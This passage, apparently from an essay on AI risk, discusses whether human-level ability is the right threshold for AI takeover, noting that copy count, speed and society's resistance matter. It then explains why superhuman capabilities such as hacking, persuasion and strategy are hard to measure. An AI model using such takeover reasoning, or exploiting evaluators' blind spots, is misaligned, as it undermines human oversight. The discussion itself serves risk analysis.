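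Human-level ability could also be too low a standard. One AI as capable as one person would have about as much chance of taking over the world as that person does. Whether AIs could take over depends on how many copies can run, how fast they work and how well the rest of society can resist them.

AI abilities are harder to measure once they exceed those of the people testing them. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, explains that a grandmaster who keeps losing to a chess program can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly better or vastly better. Researchers find out by making programs play each other. They can test hacking in a similar way, by setting AI attackers against AI defenders, and persuasion by having two systems argue opposite sides to the same audience. Strategy, which both Bostrom and Carlsmith list, may be the ability whose growth is hardest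 to measure, because nobody can rerun a war or a decade of politics a thousand times to see which strategist wins most often.
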